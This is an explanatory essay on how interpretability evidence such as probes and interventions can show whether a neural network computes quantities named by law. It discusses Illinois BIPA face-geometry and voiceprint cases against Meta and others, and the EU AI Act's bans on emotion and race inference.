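# Using interpretability evidence to show whether a network computes a legally regulated quantity

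## What laws name, and what it means for a network to compute it

Some laws apply to a computer system only if it performs a particular computation. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they scan a person's face geometry. The European Union bans software that infers employees' emotions from their faces or voices. American employers and lenders may not base decisions about people on race or sex. Applying such a law to software requires finding out whether the software computes the regulated quantity, meaning the measurement, inference or input that the law names. This is difficult when the software is a trained neural network. Interpretability, the field that studies how such networks work inside, is the obvious place to look for help.

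In ordinary software, an expert can usually find the line that computes a given quantity. A programmer who wants the ratio of eye distance to face width writes something like `ratio = eye_distance / face_width`. Even if the program is long and badly written, that division is in the code because somebody decided to put it there.

A neural network has code too, but the code does little more than multiply and add, and it is much the same whether the network recognises faces or sorts loan applications. The difference lies in the weights, the numbers the code multiplies by. Large networks have billions of weights, and no programmer picks them. A training procedure sets them by running the network on examples, measuring the error in the output, shifting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times.

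Two sides can agree on every line of a program and still disagree about what it does. In *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2018), a lawsuit over Facebook's photo-tagging feature, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the parties did not seriously dispute the literal text of the source code but gave strongly conflicting accounts of how the software processed faces. Facebook said the technology "learns for itself what distinguishes different faces", using unknown criteria. Handing over the weights as well would not have settled the dispute. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function, and that this complete description would still not explain why the model behaves as it does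 in a given case.

### The wording of the laws

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) defines "biometric identifier" to cover fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and any "scan of hand or face geometry" (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/10*). The same section excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair colour or eye colour. It adds a wider category, "biometric information", for anything "based on an individual's biometric identifier used to identify an individual", however a company captures, converts or stores it. The section does not define "scan" or "geometry".

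The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, which must be "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces this definition as consolidated in July 2026. Article 5(1)(f), whose current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits the sale or use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 to deal with AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but did not change the wording of the emotion ban.

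Rules about race and sex mostly concern the reason for a decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate "because of" race or sex, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" either. Neither phrase mentions a computation. Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act, by contrast, prohibits the inference itself. It bans biometric systems that categorise people individually "to deduce or infer their race" or certain other traits, including sexual orientation but not sex, whether or not anyone loses a job or a loan as a result.

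Technical safety rules can be more exact. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021 (United Nations, 2020), covers cars that keep themselves in their lane. In the 2021 text, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the minimum following distance "shall be calculated using the formula" d = v × t, where v is the car's present speed in metres per second and t is the minimum time gap to the vehicle in front. At 60 km/h the time gap is 1.6 seconds, so the minimum distance is about 27 metres.

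### Layers, activations and embeddings

A network works in layers. A photograph enters as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel. The first layer calculates a new list from it, the next layer calculates another list from that one, and so on to the output. Every number in a new list is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old list, which then passes through a simple fixed rule, such as replacing anything negative with zero. In symbols, a layer does this:

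new list = f(W × old list + b)

Here W and b are the learned weights and f is the fixed rule. An internal layer's activations are the list of numbers it produces for a given input, and a unit is one position in that list.

Face recognition networks also often output a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings similar for photographs of the same person and dissimilar for photographs of different people, and the software recognises a face by comparing its embedding with stored ones. Facebook called its version a face signature, which the Ninth Circuit described in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) as a string of numbers that represents a particular image of a face. The positions in an embedding are unlabelled, and one of them might vary with the width of the nose, the lighting, or some mixture that has no name in English.

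### Four things that "computes" can mean

Suppose an expert testifies that a network computes the ratio of eye distance to face width. The expert could mean any of the following.

- The network *tracks* the ratio: its output changes with the ratio in the way that a correct computation of it would.
- The network *encodes* the ratio: someone can recover the ratio from the activations.
- The network *uses* the ratio: changing its internal representation of the ratio changes the output accordingly.
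- The network *implements* a stated procedure for the ratio: the steps of the procedure correspond to parts of the network, and interventions, which are deliberate changes to the activations during a run, confirm the correspondence.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. Inputs and outputs are enough to show tracking. To show encoding, researchers usually train a small model, called a probe, to predict the quantity from the network's activations. Claims about use or implementation require interventions. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list "correlation mistaken for causation" as the characteristic pitfall of probing and advise following every probe with a causal test.

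A toy network shows how much the claims differ. It classifies whether a face has wide-set eyes, meaning that the ratio of eye distance d to face width w is above 0.45. To keep the arithmetic short, its input is four horizontal positions in pixels, for the two pupils and the two edges of the face, which determine d and w. The network has two layers between its input and output. Training could produce many different sets of weights for this design, and the code would be the same for all of them.

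Imagine weights under which the middle layers carry a single number, d − 0.45w, and the output is "yes" when that number is positive. This happens exactly when the ratio exceeds 0.45, so from the outside the network is faultless: it tracks. But the middle layers do not encode the ratio. A face 120 pixels wide with eyes 60 apart has a ratio of 0.50 and gives 60 − 54 = 6. A face 200 pixels wide with eyes 96 apart has a ratio of 0.48 and gives 96 − 90 = 6. The activations are identical, so nobody, however clever, could recover the ratio from them. (Oddly, if the software first scaled every face to the same width, the very same weights would encode the ratio, since only d would then vary. Whether a network encodes something depends partly on what people feed it.)

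Now suppose the middle layers carry three numbers, d, w and d − 0.45w, and the weights leading from d and w to the output are zero. An analyst can recover the ratio d/w perfectly by dividing the first activation by the second. But an experimenter can set those two activations to any values without changing the output, which depends only on the third number, so the network encodes the ratio without using it. Millière and Buckner compare this to block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough apparatus, one might decode the word from the ripples, but this would not be evidence that the pond represents the word.

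Encoding is also easy to achieve. The four input positions determine the ratio whatever the weights are, just as a sharp frontal photograph does. "The network encodes face geometry" therefore means little unless the expert also states which layer encodes it and how much work it took to recover it.

A network could use the ratio without implementing the procedure "measure the eye distance, measure the face width, divide". Suppose one unit in the second middle layer holds the ratio, and the output compares it with 0.45. Raising that unit by hand from 0.40 to 0.50 flips the answer from "no" to "yes", as it should. Suppose also that the layer before has several hundred units, each of which responds to one arrangement of the four positions that often occurred in training, and that the ratio unit blends the ratios that go with the best-fitting arrangements. No part of this network holds the face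 width, and nothing in it divides. To implement the procedure, the network would need one part that carries the eye distance d, another that carries the face width w and a later part that carries their quotient, and changing one of these parts by hand would have to change the results that depend on it correctly. For example, with d at 60, replacing a width of 120 with a width of 150 should lower the quotient from 0.50 to 0.40 and change the answer from "yes" to "no".

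The four claims do not form a hierarchy in which each includes those below it. For example, a face-recognition network might use the ratio as one of hundreds of features in its embedding without any part of its output tracking the ratio, meaning rising and falling with it as a correct measurement would.

### Which claim each law seems to require

Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring that a system implement a particular calculation, since it prescribes a formula. But the same paragraph requires the car to keep at least the minimum distance from the vehicle in front, and the formula can be read as an instruction to whoever checks the car. On that reading, a network that never multiplies speed by time complies as long as it keeps the car far enough back. It need not even track the minimum distance, since a car that always leaves 50 metres where the formula gives 27 also complies.

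"Because of" and "on the basis of" are causal phrases, which suggests that they refer to *uses*. On the account of causation that Millière and Buckner set out, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. If X is the network's representation of race and Y is the loan decision, this is nearly the definition of *uses* given above. On this reading, a lender has not decided on the basis of race if its network encodes applicants' race but the encoding doesn't affect the decision. But the statutes do not specify what X is. It might be a field on the application form, a pattern in the activations, or the applicant's actual race, which can affect the decision through a proxy, a permitted input that stands in for it.

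The ban on systems that "deduce or infer" race looks easier, because a system that categorises people will normally output a category, which one can check against the facts. A harder case is a network that outputs something else, such as an age estimate, but encodes race in the process. The phrase "categorise individually" suggests that merely encoding race is not enough for the ban to apply, though the text does not say so explicitly.

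To say that an output tracks a quantity, one needs a correct computation to compare it with. For emotions, unlike faces, there may be no such computation. The AI Act's recitals, quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition. But a system that misreads anger can hardly escape the ban by being wrong, so the ban seems to require only that the system draw an inference, good or bad. The Commission distinguishes "identifying", in which software compares a face or voice with a pre-programmed emotion, from "inferring", which includes machine learning, and reads the ban as covering both. Liability therefore does not depend on whether the system uses explicit code or learned weights, so applying the ban does not require showing that a network *implements* a particular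 computation.

The Commission's treatment of smiles shows why the distinction between *encodes* and *uses* still matters. In the Commission's view, observing that a person is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. Detecting the smile falls under the ban once it serves to infer the emotion. Consider a network that scores call-centre staff from video and gives higher scores to people who smile. It might go straight from smile to score, or it might infer happiness from the smile and base the score on that. The output is the same either way, so only evidence from inside the network could separate the two. For sellers, the Commission goes further in a footnote that extends the condition to technology "capable of inferring emotions", which is nearer to *encodes*. The guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*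 notes, and they leave some cases unsettled. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber. It also finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers intentions, which the Act's definition mentions but the ban does not.

Emotion recognition that falls outside the ban counts as high-risk, and its makers will have to file technical documentation. These requirements apply from 2 December 2027, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) quotes the Act's requirement that the documentation cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". This seems to require makers to explain what the system implements, so the Act may require one kind of evidence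 to prove a breach and another to complete a filing.

BIPA is the hardest law to classify. Facebook argued that a scan of face geometry means an express measurement, such as the distance between the eyes and the nose, which amounts to an *implements* reading. The California court rejected that argument. A looser reading would cover any list of numbers that encodes the geometry, but the Act excludes photographs, which encode it about as well as anything could. One might reply that the exclusion also supports the looser reading, because legislators only exclude what a rule would otherwise cover. Alternatively, "scan" may imply that the software examines the geometry to extract something from it, in which case the question is whether the network uses the geometry. The phrase "used to identify an individual", in the definition of biometric information, refers instead to what a company does with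 the numbers. Proving that kind of use requires knowing how the whole product works, including the parts that are ordinary code.

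## Court cases on whether a network scans face geometry

By 2011 Facebook offered American users a feature called Tag Suggestions, which looked for a user's friends in newly uploaded photographs and suggested their names as labels. Illinois users sued, arguing that the feature collected scans of their face geometry without the notice and consent that BIPA requires. In 2018 both sides asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, available when no material fact is in genuine dispute. They filed several hundred pages of emails, testimony and expert opinions. On 14 May Judge James Donato refused both requests. The parties agreed on the text of the source code but disagreed about what it did with a photograph of a face, which Donato called "a quintessential dispute of fact for the jury".

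### The evidence about DeepFace

Some of the plaintiffs' best evidence came from a paper by Facebook's own researchers on a face recognition network called DeepFace. Facebook agreed that the paper described its technology, and the company pointed to no specific differences. The software in the paper first finds six landmarks, which mark the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the mouth. It then "aligns" the face, using a three-dimensional model to put each facial region at a fixed place in the image. The researchers wrote that the system's success depended heavily on this step. In the next step, "representation", the network captures correlations between distant parts of the face, such as between the position and shape of the eyes and those of the mouth.

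Atif Hashmi, the plaintiffs' expert, examined the source code and said that the alignment step uses facial geometry to locate the eyes, nose, mouth, chin and other landmarks, which allows the software to reconstruct the face in frontal view. He said the representation step then extracts increasingly complex features and produces a set of numbers that represent the landmarks or features in the image. The plaintiffs also produced internal emails indicating that Facebook understood it was collecting what people normally call biometric data.

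Matthew Turk, Facebook's expert, said that the technology analyses all the pixels in a face image and does not explicitly detect "human-notable" features, meaning those a person would pick out. It had learned through trial and error in training which properties of the pixel values best distinguish faces, and it combined these across the entire image. Turk added that it would calculate a face signature even from a picture of something other than a face.

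The two opinions conflict less than they seem to. Hashmi's is strongest on alignment. A step that outputs the position of each eye has located the eyes. The software also uses these landmarks, because it straightens the image by their positions, and changing them would change the image that the network receives. Source code is a weaker basis for an opinion about representation, because the features that a layer extracts depend on the weights. To show that a face signature contains information about the shape of the nose, a researcher would normally train a probe or intervene on the activations. Donato's summary of the evidence mentions no such test by either expert.

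Turk's remark about pictures without faces proves little. A network multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, so it will produce a signature for a teapot. A bathroom scale will likewise give a reading for a suitcase, and it still measures body weight when a person stands on it. Nor does analysing every pixel rule out geometry, since a photograph contains the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth only in the form of pixels. A network that takes them all in might respond mainly to that arrangement, mainly to skin texture, or to both. Facebook's own statement that the criteria were "unknown" leaves each of these open: a company that does not know its network's criteria can hardly know that geometry is not among them. (The plaintiffs could not have relied on this for long, though. At trial they would have had to prove that the software scanned geometry, and ignorance on both sides would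 have favoured Facebook.)

### What the judge took "geometry" to mean

Facebook tried to avoid trial by arguing that "scan" means an express measurement of facial features. It argued that if the software made no such measurement, a jury had nothing to decide.

Donato replied that this left open what happens when the software runs. He also thought the definition was too narrow. BIPA does not define "scan", so he used a dictionary, which defines it as examining by observation or checking, or systematically in order to obtain data. In everyday use, "geometry" can mean a configuration, or relative arrangement of parts. These definitions do not require measuring distances, depths or angles. Donato added that the Illinois legislature clearly intended to regulate new biometric technology in any form, and that limiting the law to literal measurement would not fit that intention.

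The argument from intention is the strongest of these for neural networks. Under Facebook's reading, a company could avoid the Act by replacing a program that measures faces with a network trained to do the same job, without better protecting the people in the photographs. Donato's reading prevents this because it does not require the network to implement any particular procedure.

But it gives a jury little guidance. Taken literally, the dictionary definitions nearly cover an office scanner scanning a portrait. The scanner examines the portrait systematically, obtains data from it, and so records how the parts of the face are arranged, but it produces only a photograph, which BIPA excludes. Presumably Donato meant that the software must examine the arrangement itself and base its numbers on it, which would be close to *uses*. He did not say so, or explain what evidence would show it. Facebook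 also argued that the exclusion of photographs covers any data that software derives from them, but Donato had already rejected that argument, as had three other federal courts.

Facebook settled for $650 million before a jury heard the experts. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), a pleading in a later suit against the company, ranks the settlement among the three largest biometric-privacy settlements in American history. The amount is poor evidence of what the network computed. BIPA sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so $650 million is what Facebook would have owed to 650,000 people at the lower rate. The class covered users across Illinois, so a company might pay that much to avoid even a modest risk of losing.

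### *Zellmer v. Meta*

Clayton Zellmer has never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook made face signatures from them. His lawsuit also came before Donato, who granted Meta (Facebook's new name) summary judgment on the consent claim in 2022, reasoning that the company could not get permission from every stranger whose face appeared in a photograph. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in June 2024 because BIPA protects non-users too. It still upheld the judgment, finding that face signatures cannot identify non-users.

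This ground rested on a reading of the Act that several lower courts had already adopted. BIPA defines "biometric identifier" with a list, and Zellmer argued that anything on the list counts, including any scan of face geometry. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because an identifier, in ordinary English, is something that identifies, and everything on the list is unique to a person. It relied on a Supreme Court case about a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on surfaces at her husband's mistress's home and on her car. The chemicals fit the statutory definition of a chemical weapon, but the Supreme Court considered the ordinary meaning of the phrase and held that the statute did not cover what she did. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly that a scan of face geometry falls outside BIPA if it cannot identify anyone. The scan only has to be capable of identifying someone, even if the company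 never uses it to do so.

In the background to its opinion, the court had described Tag Suggestions as a process with four stages:

1. Detection: the software looks for human faces in a photograph and crops each one.
2. Alignment: it centres the cropped face, turns it to the front and scales it.
3. Representation: it tries to convert the aligned face into a face signature.
4. Classification: it compares the signature with "face templates", which Facebook made only for its users. The comparison covers users who had turned on face recognition and had a connection to the person who uploaded the photograph. The software then deletes the signature, whether or not it found a match.

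Meta's evidence about the third stage came from Gary McCoy, a product manager. He declared that the numbers in a signature reveal no geometric information about the face and do not correspond to features like the eyes or nose, or to distances between them. He described the signature as an abstract representation that a proprietary algorithm computed through millions of pixel comparisons. He said that it "cannot be reverse-engineered", that Facebook did not store it, and that nobody could use it to identify a non-user.

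Zellmer replied that a face signature can predict a person's age and gender, that Meta's system activates a "recognizable indicator" for a face, and that the signatures include the face's coordinates within the photograph, which give the face's dimensions. The court was not persuaded. Gender narrows the candidates to about half the population, and adding age still does not identify anyone. The predictions were also unreliable, since the system had once matched Zellmer to a woman. The indicator showed only that an image contained a face, and the coordinates showed only how large the face was.

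The court is right that age and gender are not enough to identify someone in the general population. In a state of 12.8 million people, roughly the population of Illinois, knowing someone's gender and exact age in years would still leave about 80,000 candidates. But Tag Suggestions searched among an uploader's connections, and in a group of 200 people the same two facts might leave only a handful.

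The age and gender evidence was better suited to showing what a signature encodes. If someone can predict a person's gender from a signature's numbers, the numbers carry some information about the face, whatever McCoy meant by calling them abstract. This would not prove that they carry geometry, because a network might infer gender from hair or make-up. But it was a reason to examine the numbers more closely, which the court did not need to do once it had decided that the test was identification.

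### "On the record before us"

The court limited its conclusion with the words "on the record before us". A party who opposes summary judgment has to point to specific facts that a jury could rely on, and the court found that Zellmer had not, so Meta won. The ruling therefore does not establish that face signatures in general lack geometry or cannot identify people. Another plaintiff, with an expert who had tested the network, might get a different result about the same software.

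As a product manager, McCoy could learn from daily work that the software deletes signatures. But finding out whether the numbers in a signature reveal face geometry, or whether anyone could reverse-engineer them, requires trying to extract that information. No such attempt appears in the opinion, although researchers have reconstructed recognisable faces from the embeddings of other networks. Even if no single number in a signature corresponds to the nose or the distance between the eyes, the numbers together could determine both, just as two activations in the earlier toy network determined the ratio.

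Courts accept insiders' accounts of how a system works. In *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, the plaintiffs said that Amazon's call-centre software had helped another company take callers' voiceprints. They asked the judge to strike declarations by two senior Amazon engineers as disguised expert opinion. The judge refused because the engineers had described facts they knew from their jobs, and Amazon won on the ground that the events took place mainly outside Illinois. That approach seems reasonable for questions such as which servers received the calls and which company authenticated the callers, but an engineer who helped build a network doesn't necessarily know from that work what its activations encode.

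Tag Suggestions was meant to identify people, and it did so by comparing their face signatures with templates, which is a further difficulty for the claim that signatures "cannot identify". Zellmer's signature could not identify him because Meta had no template to compare it with, and this is a fact about Meta's database more than about the numbers in the signature. Similarly, a fingerprint is still a fingerprint when the police have no match on file. The court wrote that the items on BIPA's list can identify a person "in the proper context".

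A defender of the ruling could reply that a fingerprint stays on the window, whereas a face signature existed for a tiny fraction of a second, so nobody could have put it in the proper context. This is a good reply, but it depends on the signature's deletion, not on how the network represents faces. The court also left open whether making a signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it.

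### Why the two cases came out differently

*In re Facebook* and *Zellmer* concerned the same feature, but Facebook won only *Zellmer*. One reason is that the evidence concerned different stages. In 2018 the clearest evidence of geometry came from alignment, where the DeepFace system located the eyes, nose and mouth. In *Zellmer*, in 2024, the Ninth Circuit called representation the focus of the appeal. It described alignment as centring, turning and scaling the face, and did not mention landmarks. An expert who examines alignment will find that the product locates a person's eyes. For the same photograph, an expert who examines the learned numbers may correctly find that the signature does not give the distance between them.

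The two cases also differed in their evidence and plaintiffs. Donato had two experts who disagreed, while the Ninth Circuit in Zellmer's case had a declaration from one side and, in its view, nothing that contradicted it. The plaintiffs in the first case were Facebook users, and the Ninth Circuit allowed their suit to continue in 2019 because they alleged that Facebook had created face templates of them, but Facebook never made a template of Zellmer.

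Finally, the legal question changed after *Zellmer*. Donato had asked only whether the software scans the arrangement of a face, but a plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit must now also show that the resulting data can identify someone. The two requirements are easiest to meet at different stages. The landmarks found during alignment are geometry by any definition, but six points used to straighten a photograph may not identify a person. The signature can identify a person, at least when there is a template to compare it with, but the experts disputed whether it contains geometry. A plaintiff might argue that the stages form a single process that scans geometry at the beginning and identifies people at the end, which seems a natural way to describe the product. *Zellmer* did not test this argument, because the closest evidence Zellmer had was the coordinates of the face.

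### Copies, faces and names

Four days before *Zellmer*, a federal court in Illinois decided *Martell v. X Corp.*, in which the question of geometry was much easier. A user of the social network X complained that it had made a "hash", a short digital signature, of a photograph he uploaded. X used software called PhotoDNA to compare hashes and find copies of the same image. According to Ferrero's 2025 law-review comment *Identifiable to Whom?*, the judge dismissed the complaint because checking whether two images are the same "does not imply the use of facial geometry". The hash could have been a biometric identifier if it had stored a scan of the faces in the photograph.

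Comparing inputs and outputs could help to settle the distinction in *Martell*. Given two different photographs of the same person, software that looks for copies should treat them as unrelated, while software that recognises faces should treat them as similar. A face network would produce similar signatures for both, since training rewards that, but this result would not show whether the network tells people apart by geometry or by something else. *Martell* was an easy case because there was no sign that the software distinguished people at all.

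Ferrero focuses mainly on how later courts have interpreted *Zellmer*. The Ninth Circuit held that an identifier must be able to identify a person, but it did not say who must be able to make the identification. The lower courts that Ferrero discusses have concluded that it must be the company that collects the data. In *Tibbs v. Arlo Technologies*, delivery drivers sued the maker of home security cameras, and the judge let the case continue because the drivers had alleged that Arlo itself could identify them. In *G.T. v. Samsung*, a judge dismissed a complaint about face templates on phones because the plaintiffs had not alleged that collecting the data enabled Samsung to determine their identities.

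An older case, *Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy*, shows that this version of the test depends little on the software. Customers alleged that CVS had scanned their face geometry while taking passport photographs. The judge dismissed the first complaint because it did not allege that CVS had names or addresses to connect with the scans. The customers then added that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a terminal in the store, and the new complaint was sufficient. The scanning software was the same in both complaints, so no probe or intervention on it could have revealed the difference.

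Ferrero objects that the narrow reading would let companies gather face data from millions of strangers, or pass it to another firm that can name them, and still avoid the Act. Data brokers make this more worrying because they hold the information that links a face to a name. Ferrero proposes that a scan should count if anyone, not just the collector, could use it to single out one individual. This seems closer to the purpose of the Act, since legislators worried that people cannot replace compromised biometrics. It would also make technical evidence more important, because a court would have to ask what a capable outsider could recover from the numbers. Ferrero thinks *Zellmer* would be decided the same way, since nobody could identify Zellmer from a signature. But this relies on the same claim McCoy made, and under Ferrero's test a plaintiff would have good reason to hire someone to check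 it.

On either version, a system can explicitly measure faces and remain outside the Act. Ferrero discusses *Perry v. Omnitracs*, in which truck drivers complained about cameras that locate the eyes and detect whether they are closed. In Ferrero's view, this would not have been a scan of face geometry, because it detected behaviour and did not single out drivers. The drivers withdrew the case before any ruling on the point. Ferrero's conclusion is surprising for software that locates a person's eyes, but it follows from the premise that a scan of face geometry is by definition able to identify someone. On that premise, the word "geometry" adds little.

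In *Hartman v. Meta Platforms*, the plaintiffs say that Meta scanned their faces to place filters, such as cat ears, over them in its Messenger apps. Meta replied that the technology only estimates where the parts of a face are and cannot identify anyone. In September 2024 the judge said that discovery might prove Meta right, but found it plausible that an estimate of where someone's facial features are could identify them. The next ruling, in February 2026, decided only that Illinois law applies (Swift, 2026, *Meta loss in US biometric privacy case in Ill. underscores facial-filter risks*). The question of what the filter software computes remains open, and the case may test it.

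Judges disagree about whether a biometric identifier must be able to identify a person. Ferrero cites two 2024 rulings, *Konow v. Brink's* and *Brown v. AS Beauty Group*, in which federal judges in Illinois found no such requirement in the Act. *Zellmer* does not bind courts in Illinois, and the Illinois Supreme Court had not addressed the question when Ferrero wrote.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Illinois, decided several BIPA cases in 2026 on other grounds:

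- *Clay v. Union Pacific* concerned only damages, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains.
- *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks*, about a virtual try-on for glasses, turned on an exemption for health care, according to DiCello Levitt's *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026).
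- *Cisneros v. Nuance*, about voice identification, ended with a finding that the defendant was exempt from the Act, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc.* (2026).
- *G.T. v. Samsung* reached the court on appeal, and Samsung won because it did not control data that stayed on users' phones. The judges assumed without deciding that face templates are covered, as Mayer Brown notes in *BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains on a User's Device* (2026).

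### Voiceprints

The 2026 ruling closest to the question in *Zellmer* is about voiceprints, which BIPA lists beside scans of face geometry. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger, sued Meta in 2023. She alleges that Meta created voiceprints from her dictated messages, voice recordings and calls.

The first important dispute in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, was over what Meta had to disclose. Delgado wanted evidence of what Meta's technology could do with voice data and of any instances in which Meta had identified people from it. Meta had limited its answers to technology "set up" to process the voices of Illinois users of Facebook or Messenger. In January 2025, Judge Susan Illston ordered Meta to remove that limit. She emphasised that the Ninth Circuit had decided *Zellmer* only after the parties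 had exchanged evidence and the court had reviewed in detail how Meta made, used and stored face signatures. *Zellmer* therefore helped Delgado get the kind of information that could produce a different record.

In May 2026 Illston denied Meta summary judgment. Meta had argued that BIPA does not cover mere recordings and that it had never used Delgado's recordings to identify her. According to *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Illston replied that the question was whether it could. Delgado had produced evidence that Meta had the means to link recordings to users, including account links and probabilistic matching systems. Illston also rejected the argument that a voiceprint requires "enrolment", in which a person formally supplies a voice sample under their name. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. MLex's *Meta may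 be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) describes the disputed fact as whether Meta can identify Delgado from the recordings she uploaded.

*Zellmer* and *Delgado* apply the same test to different things, and in both cases the evidence about what Meta could do decided the motion. In *Zellmer*, the court asked what someone could do with a face signature, which is the output of a network. In *Delgado*, the test starts from a recording, which is the input, and includes what Meta's other systems could do with it. Evidence about the inside of any particular network matters less under the *Delgado* approach, because a company may be able to identify a speaker even if it has never run the software needed to do so.

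When Meta asked for an immediate appeal, it argued that a recording does not become a voiceprint merely because a company could convert it into other data that would identify the speaker (MLex, *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026). The argument has some force. If the possibility of conversion were enough, almost any clear recording held by a company with good speech technology would be a voiceprint, and the Act's separate word for voiceprints would add little. BIPA avoids the same problem with photographs by excluding them, but it has no similar exclusion for sound recordings. The legislature may have been content for recordings to count, or it may have thought the difference between a recording and a voiceprint too obvious to mention. Illston refused the appeal in July, reasoning that *Zellmer* already supplies the legal standard (MLex, *Meta fails to get quick appeal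 in US case over voiceprints*, 2026).

A pending case against Apple may again raise the question of what a model does in ordinary operation. An Illinois state court has certified a class of people who used Apple's voice assistant Siri, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026). Apple pointed out that Siri had optional features and that its speech recognition had changed over the years, but the court found that the claims rested on a speech recognition process that worked uniformly for everyone in the class. If that process creates voiceprints, it presumably does so for all of them. Recognising words does not obviously require recognising speakers, but a network could encode who is speaking as a by-product of working out what they said. The plaintiffs will have to persuade a court that this, or something more, amounts to a voiceprint.

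## Probes and what can be read out of a network

An expert can test whether a speech recogniser encodes who is speaking, or whether a face signature encodes the shape of a face. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained on a network's activations. Probes need little computing power and are fairly easy to explain to a judge. They also go wrong in several well-known ways, most of which make a network seem to compute more than it does.

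### How a probe works

An expert might want to know whether a face network's embedding contains the ratio of eye distance to face width.

1. Collect photographs of faces and measure the ratio in each one, by hand or with separate software.
2. Run the network on every photograph and record the activations at the layer in question.
3. Set some of the photographs aside for testing.
4. Fit the probe to the rest, adjusting its weights until its predictions come as close as possible to the measured ratios.
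5. Apply the probe to the photographs set aside and score its predictions.

The network under study stays the same throughout, and only the probe learns. The most common type is the linear probe, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write as ŷ = g(Wh + b). Here h is the list of activations, W and b are the weights the probe learns, and g turns the result into the right form, such as a probability for each category. For a single measurement g does nothing, and the probe is just a weighted sum:

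predicted ratio = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

If the quantity is a category, such as sex, experts usually report accuracy, the share of test cases the probe gets right. Accuracy means little without a comparison, since a probe that always answers "man" scores 90% on a set of photographs in which 90% of the people are men. For measurements the usual score is explained variance, or R²:

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors, added up) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average, added up)

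An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average.

A perfect probe score shows that a quantity can be read from a layer, but not that the network uses it. If a hidden layer holds two numbers, x1 and x2, and the network's output is three times x2, a linear probe for x1 will learn a weight of 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. It will predict x1 perfectly even though x1 doesn't affect the output.

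| x1 | x2 | Network's output | Probe's prediction of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

The probe predicts x1 with an R² of 1, so the layer does contain x1. But the first two rows differ only in x1 and have the same output, so an expert who testified that the network bases its output on x1 would be wrong.

### False positives

A probe is itself a trained model, and a large enough one can compute a quantity itself rather than read it from the network. A large probe could learn to measure faces from raw pixels, and its success would not be evidence about any other network. Even a linear probe can memorise its training labels. If each embedding has 512 numbers, a linear probe has 513 adjustable weights, enough to reproduce almost any set of yes-or-no labels for 500 faces, including labels assigned by coin toss.

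Testing on new photographs catches this only if they are new in the right way. Suppose an expert tosses a coin for each of 500 people and trains a probe to predict the result from their photographs. Face networks give similar embeddings to photographs of the same person, so the probe may do well even on new photographs of these people, by recognising them and recalling the toss. This is an example of a control task, an idea that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 for language models. They proposed reporting a probe's selectivity:

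selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe predicts sex with 97% accuracy and labels assigned by coin toss with 92%, its selectivity is only 5 points, so the 97% is weak evidence that the embedding represents sex.

A further simple remedy for faces is to test the probe on people who were not in its training data. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) did this in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, where they searched face embeddings with written descriptions. One of their datasets, UTKFace, did not identify the people in it, so they grouped its faces by similarity and repeated the test with no group split between the training and test sets. Their search scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.03, so memorised faces contributed little.

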